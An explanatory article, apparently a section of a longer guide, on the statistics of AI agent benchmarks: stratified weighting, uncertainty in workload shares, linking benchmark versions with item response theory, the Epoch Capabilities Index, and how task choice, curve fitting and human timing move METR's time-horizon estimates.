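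Real results vary both between questions and between attempts at the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about tables, the models were fairly consistent on any one question but did much better on some questions than others. On questions about logical validity, they varied less between questions and more between attempts at the same one. Additional runs would therefore reduce uncertainty in the average score more for the logic questions than for the table problems, and the reverse is true of additional questions.

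The choice of measure can change how strongly results support a ranking. NIST tested 22 models, and its results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, suggest that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is the relevant measure for a firm choosing an agent, since its customers won't send the benchmark's questions. But the wider margin of error for generalized accuracy is only meaningful if the cases resemble a random draw from the requests the firm cares about, and no formula can ensure that when a designer wrote the cases by hand.

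### When the shares are uncertain

The weighted score is only as accurate as the shares used to calculate it. Suppose the firm has two employees label 500 past requests, and they find five hostile ones. The estimated share is 1%, but the true figure could plausibly be between 0.3% and 2.3%. The shares also change over time, so awkward requests might be 5% of the total in a quiet month and 20% after Christmas.

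With the example's pass rates, and with $W_a$ and $W_h$ as the awkward and hostile shares, the score in percent is

$$98 - 28\,W_a - 68\,W_h$$

The result ranges from 90.8% to 96.4% across those plausible shares, and each end also has a sampling margin of nearly three points. The designer should publish this range beside the central figure of 94.8%, because a reader who sees only "94.8%, plus or minus 2.6" will think the result is more certain than it is.

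A range is even more useful when comparing agents. Suppose a rival agent passes 96% of routine cases, 85% of awkward ones and 60% of hostile ones. With the central shares, it is 0.15 percentage points behind. With the most difficult plausible mix, it leads 93.0% to 90.8%. If hostile requests stay at 1%, the rival takes the lead once awkward requests exceed about 10% of the workload. A firm can learn more from that crossover point than from a ranking, because it can check whether its own share of awkward requests is above or below it.

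### Variety within a stratum

Weighting corrects the balance between strata but not the balance within them. Suppose half of the awkward test cases have vague customers and half have customers who wander off topic, and the agent passes 90% of the first group and 50% of the second. The stratum's pass rate is then 70%. If four in five of the firm's awkward customers actually wander off topic, the rate should be 58%. The overall score falls by only about one point, but anyone who relied on the awkward stratum's own score would overestimate the agent's pass rate with those customers by 12 points.

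Drawing the cases at random within each stratum prevents this error on average. Dividing the strata more finely also helps, until each has too few cases to measure performance reliably. The benefit of stratifying also depends on how well the difficulty labels match what models find hard. On GPQA-Diamond, NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty question writers assigned and the difficulty for the 22 models. Strata based on such labels wouldn't bias a correctly weighted score, but they would do little to make it more precise.

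Models with close scores can change places when a benchmark's questions change, even if the mix of subjects and difficulty stays the same. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) rescored open models from five families on five older question benchmarks. Within each subject and band of difficulty, they kept the half of the questions that least favoured any one family over equally able models from other families, then weighted the results to preserve the original mix. The overall ranking hardly changed, but on four of the benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the pairs of models from different families that had been within one point of each other swapped places.

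Some pairs would swap with any half of the questions. When Zheng and Yang picked random halves with the same mix, 11% to 25% of the close pairs on those four benchmarks swapped. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, about a third swapped whether or not the mix changed. The study covers questions with fixed answers rather than agent tasks. Agent benchmarks are usually much smaller, so there is little reason to expect their one-point gaps to be more stable.

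### Cases missing from the source

Reweighting cannot correct for a kind of request that is missing from the test. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) treats a benchmark as a distribution over difficulty and distinguishes a mismatch between distributions, which reweighting can repair, from a gap in coverage, which requires new cases.

If one request in 10,000 involves a particular fraud, a log of 5,000 requests has about a 61% chance of containing no example. Finding none shows only that the fraud probably makes up less than about 0.06% of requests, so a firm with 10,000 requests a month could still face six a month. Leaving the fraud out changes the overall pass rate by at most 0.06 points, too little to reveal the problem, but one successful fraud might cost the firm more than hundreds of ordinary failures. The designer has to write such cases herself and report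 them separately, with no claim about their share of requests beyond that upper limit.

### Rare events in vehicle testing

Engineers who test automated vehicles have developed this approach much further, because crashes are so rare that a realistic test almost never produces one. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) made dangerous lane changes by other drivers more common in their simulations, then corrected the results for this change. They estimated that 1,000 simulated miles exposed a vehicle to as many challenging situations as 2 to 20 million miles on real roads.

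In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), Feng, Yan and colleagues extended the method from single manoeuvres to continuous highway driving. They estimated from records of real drivers how often people brake, accelerate or change lanes in a given situation, and used these frequencies to simulate a highway with ordinary traffic. Each test was 400 metres of driving.

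In the faster version of the test, the simulator checks the surrounding traffic every second. For each manoeuvre a nearby vehicle could make, it multiplies how often drivers make that manoeuvre by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash with the vehicle under test. It then adds up the results for each nearby vehicle. If any of them could cause a crash, the simulator makes dangerous manoeuvres more likely for the one with the highest total, while the others drive normally. The simulator altered fewer than 2% of the nearby vehicles' manoeuvres.

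Each crash then counts as less than one crash. If drivers make a certain lane change once in 1,000 such situations, but the test makes it happen half the time, a crash that follows counts as 0.001/0.5, or 0.002 of a crash. When the simulator has interfered several times before a crash, the crash's weight is the product of these ratios. This method applies the stratified score's correction to every decision instead of to three strata.

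Without the correction, the altered tests would greatly overstate crash rates. One of the two vehicles crashed in 4.6% of them, but in ordinary simulated traffic it crashed once every 1.54 million miles, or about once in six million tests. The corrected rates for all five types of crash matched those from ordinary simulated traffic within the study's margin of error.

To reach the same precision for the first vehicle, Feng and colleagues needed 43.9 million ordinary tests or 87,400 altered ones, about 500 times fewer. For the second, safer vehicle, they needed about 6,000 times fewer altered tests than ordinary ones.

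The estimate stays unbiased only if the altered test can still produce every situation that might cause a crash in real traffic. Feng and colleagues therefore mixed the normal frequencies into the altered ones, so that a manoeuvre their danger estimates had missed could still occur. They acknowledge that the study covers only highway driving among other vehicles, leaves out sensor failures and depends on a large amount of driving data.

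That last condition is the hardest for an agent's designer to meet. Nakash and colleagues' method of resuming a conversation with a harder reply resembles the altered highway, but correcting its failure rate would require knowing how often real customers give that reply at that point. Until a firm has such records, it can more realistically measure the shares of a few strata than assign a weight to every message.

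### What to publish

Anyone who reports a weighted score should also publish the pass rate and number of cases for each stratum. Another firm can then substitute its own shares to get a score for its workload. The shares need a source and a date, such as "500 support tickets from March to May, labelled by two employees". If the designer guessed them, she should say so and give a range.

Results for each case are even more useful, because they let readers compare agents case by case, look for broken cases and try grouping the cases differently. Zheng and Yang could do their study only because such results were public for their five benchmarks. A designer who worries that models will train on her cases can publish the results under case numbers and keep the text private.

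She should also run each case several times and report how much the results vary. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response by Princeton researchers to a NIST draft, draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models and argues that accuracy is "necessary but insufficient". However, she must not count the repeats as extra cases.

Finally, the designer should explain how she selected the cases, including which models she used as filters, how many cases she rejected and why, and whether she removed any after seeing the results. She should also name the scaffold and the user simulator, and say how many tries she gave attackers. There is no settled standard for any of this. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, whose draft practices were open for comment until the end of March 2026, described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

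### Linking an old version to a new one

When a benchmark replaces its easy or broken cases, its new scores can't be compared directly with past ones. If last year's agent scored 70% on the old version and this year's scores 60% on the new one, the newer agent could be worse, or the new cases could be harder. Comparing the two agents on anchor cases, which stay the same in both versions, can distinguish between these explanations.

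Item response theory fixes abilities and difficulties only relative to one another, so each version has its own scale. An ability $\theta$ on the new scale converts to the old one by

$$\theta_{\text{old}} = A\,\theta_{\text{new}} + B$$

where $A$ corrects for a difference in units and $B$ for a difference in the zero point. Suppose the units match, so $A=1$, and the anchors have an average difficulty of 0.4 on the old scale and −0.2 on the new one. They look easier on the new scale because its zero is set by a stronger group of agents. Since the anchors themselves haven't changed, $B$ must be 0.6, and an agent with an ability of 1.0 on the new scale has 1.6 on the old.

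*Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) estimates both constants by matching the anchors' expected scores in the two periods. This method assumes that the anchors are stable as a group, even if individual anchors drift. The assumption fails if developers have trained newer agents on the anchors. Those agents would then pass them too often, $B$ would come out too large, and the link would exaggerate the progress. Designers should also check that the anchors are identical in both periods, because tasks can be edited without changing their ID numbers, as happened in τ-bench.

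Agents can serve as anchors too. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that test designers can link two sets of questions through people who took both, but that human test-takers can rarely answer everything. Since models can answer every question, a developer can run several old models on the new version of a benchmark, if they are still available and the scaffold is the same. This can also keep a trend going when the whole suite changes, a problem METR has faced with its time horizon.

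### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts different benchmarks on one scale by using the models they have in common. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines scores from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies the item response formula with discrimination to whole benchmarks instead of single cases. The formula calculates a model's expected score from the model's capability (its value on the index), the benchmark's difficulty, and how sharply the benchmark separates models.

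Suppose an old model scores 80% on an old benchmark and 30% on a new one. A newer model takes only the new benchmark and scores 60%. If the two benchmarks separate models equally sharply, the formula implies that the newer model would score about 93% on the old one. The index makes many such comparisons at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted an earlier version of the index to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Those scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, but enough models had taken several benchmarks to connect them all.

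The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a value means nothing by itself, and only comparisons between models are informative. The score that a value predicts depends on the benchmark. A model at 150 has an expected score of 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI, although the two benchmarks have the same difficulty, because ARC-AGI separates models more sharply.

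A single number also doesn't show what each model is good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which requires understanding images. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, since few models have yet done well on them. Many of the scores come from outside sources that used different scaffolds.

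The index also depends on its mix of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had to use whole-benchmark averages because many benchmarks don't publish results for each question. They point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would therefore roughly double its influence without changing any answers. They suggest that users choose or weight the benchmarks to suit their own purposes, but a firm that did so would still get an index value, not the share of its requests that an agent would complete.

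## How the task mix moved METR's time horizon

The choice of tasks has changed some of METR's time horizon figures by half. The time horizon is the task length, in skilled human time, at which METR estimates that an agent's chance of success falls to 50%. In theory, it doesn't depend on the number of easy and hard cases in the way an average score does, so adding a hundred very short tasks to the test would raise the agent's average score without changing its time horizon. In practice, short tasks do affect the time horizon, and they do so unexpectedly.

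### From tasks to a horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software grades them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the original suite of 170 tasks. In one of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, the agent picks which of four file names belongs to a shell script. In another, which takes a person eight hours, the agent tries to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 by writing code for a graphics chip.

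METR pays experienced professionals to attempt the tasks and times them. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the durations of successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a time of two hours. If nobody produces a usable time, METR relies on an expert's estimate.

Each agent attempts every task several times, usually six to eight. METR then fits a curve to that agent's results, which gives the chance $p$ of passing a task with human time $t$:

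$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the human time at which the agent has a 50% chance of success, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. This is the formula from item response theory with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty, except that each agent has its own slope, rather than each test case.

To find $h$ and $\beta$, METR maximises a weighted sum over the tasks:

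$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}}\,\bigl[s_i\ln p_i+(1-s_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr]$$

In this sum, $s_i$ is the share of attempts at task $i$ that the agent passed, $p_i$ is the curve's prediction, and $n_i$ is the number of tasks in task $i$'s family. Some families contain up to 20 similar tasks, and the weight limits how much these near-duplicates count. A family of 16 counts four times as much as a single unrelated task, instead of 16 times as much.

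The 50% horizon is simply $h$. For the 80% horizon, setting $p$ to 0.8 makes $(t/h)^\beta$ equal to 1/4, so

$$h_{80} = h_{50}\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

An agent with a two-hour horizon may work for much less than two hours, because agents are usually much faster than people on tasks they can do. It also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 always passed about a third, never passed another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon therefore depends heavily on which two-hour tasks METR included.

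### Why better results on easy tasks can lower the horizon

The table compares two curves. The first has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a $\beta$ of 0.6, and the second has a 50% horizon of 9 hours and a $\beta$ of 1.

| Human time | Chance of success, 12-hour horizon | Chance of success, 9-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| 15 minutes | 91.1% | 97.3% |
| 1 hour | 81.6% | 90.0% |
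| 4 hours | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| 12 hours | 50.0% | 42.9% |
| 30 hours | 36.6% | 23.1% |

The agent with the nine-hour horizon does better than the other agent on all tasks shorter than about six hours. Its 80% horizon is 2.25 hours, compared with about 1.2 hours for the other agent, but it ranks lower on a chart of 50% horizons.

In March 2026, METR showed that succeeding on more tasks could move a real agent from something like the first curve to something like the second. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours. METR recalculated the model's horizons after changing every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success and leaving the results on longer tasks alone. The 50% horizon fell to nine hours, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

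This happens because the fit heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. The nine-hour curve gives an agent about a one in 540 chance of failing a one-minute task. Before weighting, a failure there lowers the sum that METR maximises by 6.3, compared with 0.7 for a failure on a task with even odds. A few failures on trivial tasks can therefore outweigh many results on long ones. These failures reduce the fitted $\beta$, which flattens the whole curve, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length.

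Results on very long tasks would normally prevent this, but METR has no tasks over 30 hours, so few results constrain the long-task end of a strong agent's curve. Of the models METR checked, only Opus 4.6, the one closest to the limit of the suite, had a substantially lower 50% horizon after METR changed the short tasks. A plain pass rate can't fall this way, because turning failures into successes always raises it.

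Until 3 March 2026, METR's software also flattened the curves by mistake, because it penalized steep slopes. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR then tried other reasonable curves, including one that never predicts more than 99.5% success. For recent models, these gave 50% horizons up to 35% lower and 80% horizons up to twice as long. The curve that best predicted results on task families left out of the fit used the same slope for every model and gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over eight hours.

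These figures generally stay within METR's margins of error, which are often a factor of two in each direction. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

### A new suite and a faster trend

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the wording or human time of 53 more. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. METR then ran 14 models on the new suite, and most of their horizons changed:

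| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

GPT-5's time horizon was 16 times that of the later GPT-4 on the old suite and is 59 times on the new one, an increase from four doublings to almost six. With the switch to the new suite, the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

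METR switched to different evaluation software at the same time, but its checks suggest that this explains only a small part of the change. The new tasks raised o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 116 with the old software, and from 78 minutes to 119 with the new software. The difference between the two increases shows how much these figures vary between runs.

METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It calls this a natural result of adding tasks without a rigid selection rule. It considers the new suite better overall and accepts that what it measures has changed slightly.

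The January results also weaken one of the main arguments for trusting the trend. Kwa and colleagues note that tasks with the same human time vary widely in difficulty for AI models. If METR happens to pick easy ones, every model's horizon will be too long. An error that doubles every horizon shifts the trend line upwards without changing its slope, so the researchers had more confidence in the growth rate than in any one model's horizon. But the new tasks changed the slope, because they lowered the horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones.

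The new doubling time is within the old margin of error of 129 to 211 days. As METR acknowledges, that margin describes how much the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks. The new suite kept 155 of the old tasks, which make up about two thirds of its total, so a change of this size is more surprising than the margin suggests.

The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. Part of this agreement between the old and new estimates comes from shared data, because METR reused the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of rerunning those models on the new suite.

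### A few tasks near the top

*How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post by shash42 on the forum LessWrong, pointed out how few tasks determined that year's results. The leading models' horizons were mostly between one and four hours, and the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range.

The post uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an example. The model passed about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes because it passed none of its attempts at tasks of two to four hours. There were only six of these longer tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, and shash42 suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model on such potentially dangerous skills. If so, six tasks on another subject might have given the model a noticeably longer horizon.

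The subjects of the tasks are also public. A developer could train a model on similar cybersecurity and machine-learning problems, and passing one or two more of the 14 tasks would significantly lengthen the model's horizon. The post argues that developers already concentrate on these skills for commercial reasons, so horizons may grow faster than ability at other work. It doesn't claim that developers are deliberately training to raise their horizons.

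METR later checked whether public tasks had inflated its results. About 15% of the new suite's tasks are public, and leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by no more than 10%. But Opus 4.6's horizon falls by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of the difference between the 12-hour and seven-hour estimates comes from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning tasks that take people about eight hours each. On four of them, Opus 4.6 passed at least 86% of its attempts, while Opus 4.5 had passed between none and half. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained Opus 4.6 on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. The tasks all involve making something run faster or score higher, which Opus 4.6 also does well elsewhere. METR suspects that the difference simply shows how much a few tasks can matter. If so,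 neither estimate is a mistake, because each describes a different mix of long tasks.

On the old suite, Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an even wider margin of error, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The new suite narrowed that range to about 3 to 12 hours. Models soon approached the limit of the new suite as well. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), the chart ended with that model.

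### Whether the horizon adds anything to a pass rate

The LessWrong post also argues that the horizon may add little information beyond a plain pass rate. Its author calculated each model's horizon from its overall pass rate and the list of task lengths, assuming the same slope for every model and ignoring which tasks the model had passed. These horizons followed the same exponential trend.

This works because of how METR spaced its tasks. They range in length from one second to 30 hours, or about 17 doublings. If METR had spread them evenly over those doublings, each doubling would contain about 6% of the tasks, so gaining six points in overall pass rate would roughly double a model's horizon. A commenter on the post noted that Opus 4.5 passed about 75% of the tasks and GPT-5 about 70%, while Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice as long.

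A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that many other curves also give an exponential trend. The employee attributed the trend to roughly steady growth in pass rates on tasks whose lengths are spread over many doublings. This answers the worry about the curve. The horizon also still has one advantage over the pass rate. If METR doubled the number of long tasks, every model's pass rate would fall, but the horizons would stay roughly the same, provided the new tasks were as hard for their length as the old ones and the curve had the right shape. METR's experience in 2026 shows that neither condition is safe to assume.

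### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR also has to determine how long each task takes a human, and those times are uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true time, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times.

Errors of this kind probably make the longest tasks look longer, on average, than they are, because a task can rank among the longest either by being long or by having its length overestimated. To gauge the effect, METR added more random error to the task times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to times with no error. For Opus 4.6, this lowered the 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. With only private tasks, the estimate was 5 hours 20 minutes.

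METR warns against relying on these figures because adding a similar amount of error sometimes had no effect on the horizon and sometimes more than doubled it. In a simpler check, METR capped every task at eight hours, which lowered recent models' horizons by only 10–15%.

The task times also depend on who does the work. Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors and METR's own programmers fix problems in METR's code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The AI agents did as well as their time horizons predicted from the contractors' times, but worse than predicted from the programmers' times. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire, rather than for someone who knows the project.

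Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, show how far the choice of people can move a horizon. Project Euler is a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs, and it records how long after publication each person submits the right answer. The researchers applied METR's method to AI results on 50 problems:

| Human time based on | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
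|---|---|---|---|
| The fastest solver | 2.7 hours | 2.7 hours | 1.7 hours |
| The fastest 5 | 4.3 hours | 3.4 hours | 2.6 hours |
| The fastest 20 | 17.9 hours | 8.4 hours | 9.2 hours |
| The fastest 50 | 107 hours | 37.5 hours | 44.9 hours |

Using longer human solving times increases GPT-5.4's horizon fortyfold, even though it solved the same tasks. Opus 4.6 is ahead of Gemini when the times come from the fastest five people but behind when they come from the fastest 20. The longer times are not credible measures of working time because many of the slower solvers probably started hours or days after publication, so Holmes and Schmitt use the fastest five. METR's timed contractors are a much better reference group, but its horizons still depend on how long those contractors take.

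### Where people and machines find different things hard

Even perfectly accurate human times would be useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI models. This is true across METR's suite as a whole. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 models and compared it with the task's human time. Difficulty rises with human time below two minutes and above 30 minutes, but hardly changes in between.

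A tenfold increase in a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore reflects much less improvement than one from 30 minutes to five hours. The flat stretch may also help explain January's large changes for GPT-4, because where four-minute and eight-minute tasks are about equally hard, a small change in pass rates can change the estimated horizon substantially.

Nguyen and Fithian's curves, which allow for the flat stretch, predicted results on unseen task families better than METR's approach on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the curves nearly coincide, so the correction barely changes the latest results. But Nguyen and Fithian warn that there could be another flat or steep stretch among tasks longer than any METR has built.

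Project Euler offers a different comparison, between the time people need and the amount of text a model generates. Holmes and Schmitt fitted the relation

$$\text{tokens per correct answer} = a \times (\text{human time})^b$$

If $b$ were 1, a model would use ten times as many tokens on a problem that took people ten times as long. For GPT-5.4, $b$ is 0.64, so it uses only about 4.4 times as many. $b$ was below 1 for 20 of the 25 model configurations, and the other five all used more elaborate scaffolds.

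This contradicts the mathematician Timothy Gowers's suggestion that machines' search time would grow faster than people's as problems get harder. However, the researchers included only problems that a model solved at least half the time, so the result doesn't show how much work a model would need to do on problems it usually fails. They also suggest that models have an advantage because they write programs quickly, which would help less in pure mathematics.

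Outside software and mathematics, the time a task takes humans can be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. In a January 2026 post, Thomas Kwa of METR reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen than for software tasks, partly because of models' poor vision. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time was only weakly related to AI success at understanding videos. A mix of software, video and screen tasks wouldn't have one meaningful horizon, because tasks that take humans the same time would differ too much in difficulty for AI.

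### The 50% and 80% horizons can rank models differently

The 80% horizon depends on the slope as well as on $h$, so one model can have a longer 50% horizon than another but a shorter 80% horizon. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) refits METR's public data and reports each model's 50% horizon and slope. The last column below shows the 80% horizon, calculated from those figures with the formula.

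| Model | 50% horizon | 1/β | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 218 min | 0.993 | 55 min |
| GPT-5 | 241 min | 1.259 | 42 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 294 min | 1.249 | 52 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 336 min | 1.156 | 68 min |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 465 min | 1.441 | 63 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 664 min | 1.649 | 68 min |

Gemini 3 Pro has the shortest 50% horizon of the six, but its 80% horizon is longer than GPT-5's and Opus 4.5's. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is almost twice as long as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, but their 80% horizons are the same. On these figures, someone who needs an agent to succeed four times out of five would have little reason to prefer Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

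The smaller differences in the last column could easily be chance. Zhao's method also differs from METR's in some details, which is enough to change the overall leader. Zhao gives GPT-5.2 the longest 50% horizon, at about 17 hours, while METR's analysis in March 2026 put Opus 4.6 first. On Project Euler, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro swap places between the 50% and 80% horizons, but their 80% horizons are about two minutes apart, far less than the margin of error.

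Kwa warns that the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement. Only two numbers describe the whole curve, so a model that improves on very hard tasks can get a flatter curve and a shorter 80% horizon. This mirrors the effect of easy tasks on Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. He says a more flexible curve would be better if there are enough tasks to fit one.

Many firms need far more than 80% reliability, but METR can't measure a 99% horizon with its current suite. Kwa estimates that doing so would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of human time, which matches the $3/n$ rule for a 1% failure rate. Far fewer than 1% of the tasks could be broken for the measurement to work. If 2% of tasks at every length were impossible, every agent's 99% horizon would be zero, because no agent could reach 99% at any length.

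### Tidier than real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic grading. Real work is often messier, so Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. Messiness therefore seems to lower the time horizon without slowing its growth, at least within the range METR tested.

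That range is narrow, because even METR's messier tasks have to suit automatic grading. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is checked automatically. None of the tasks involves a conversation with a person, so a long horizon doesn't show that an agent can handle a customer who changes the subject or withholds an order number.

METR's choice of tasks could also bias its comparison of models with people. Kwa says METR mostly builds tasks that current models can't do but that models might manage within a year or two. He acknowledges that this could introduce selection bias, even though METR tries to make the tasks equally fair to people and machines. METR doesn't keep only the questions that models failed, a practice that Kwa and colleagues criticise in other benchmarks.

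### What holds on a different mix

The long-run growth in horizons is the best-supported result. In the original data, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204, although the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, their estimates matched METR's horizons almost exactly. The chart therefore seems to show real improvement on these tasks, even where minutes are a misleading unit for it.

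The speed of growth is much less certain. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified and got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They think the difference may come from SWE-bench's time labels, which are estimates for programmers who know the code and may understate how long contractors would need on the easier tasks. On Project Euler, the doubling time was about 75 days, based on only seven models. Most of the long tasks in METR's own suite have only estimated times, and Kwa passes on a colleague's warning that a consistent error in those estimates could make progress in 2025 look faster or slower than it was.

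Very large differences between models' horizons should remain under any reasonable change of tasks. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds and o3 one of 110 minutes, about 3,300 times as long, so even with a tenfold error o3's horizon would be hundreds of times as long. Small differences can disappear when the tasks change, and Kwa says it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

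Forecasts are the least secure because they extend the trend to tasks longer than any in METR's suite, where the longest takes a person about 30 hours. Kwa and colleagues calculated that if the trend continued, AI models would reach a horizon of one month of human work, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.
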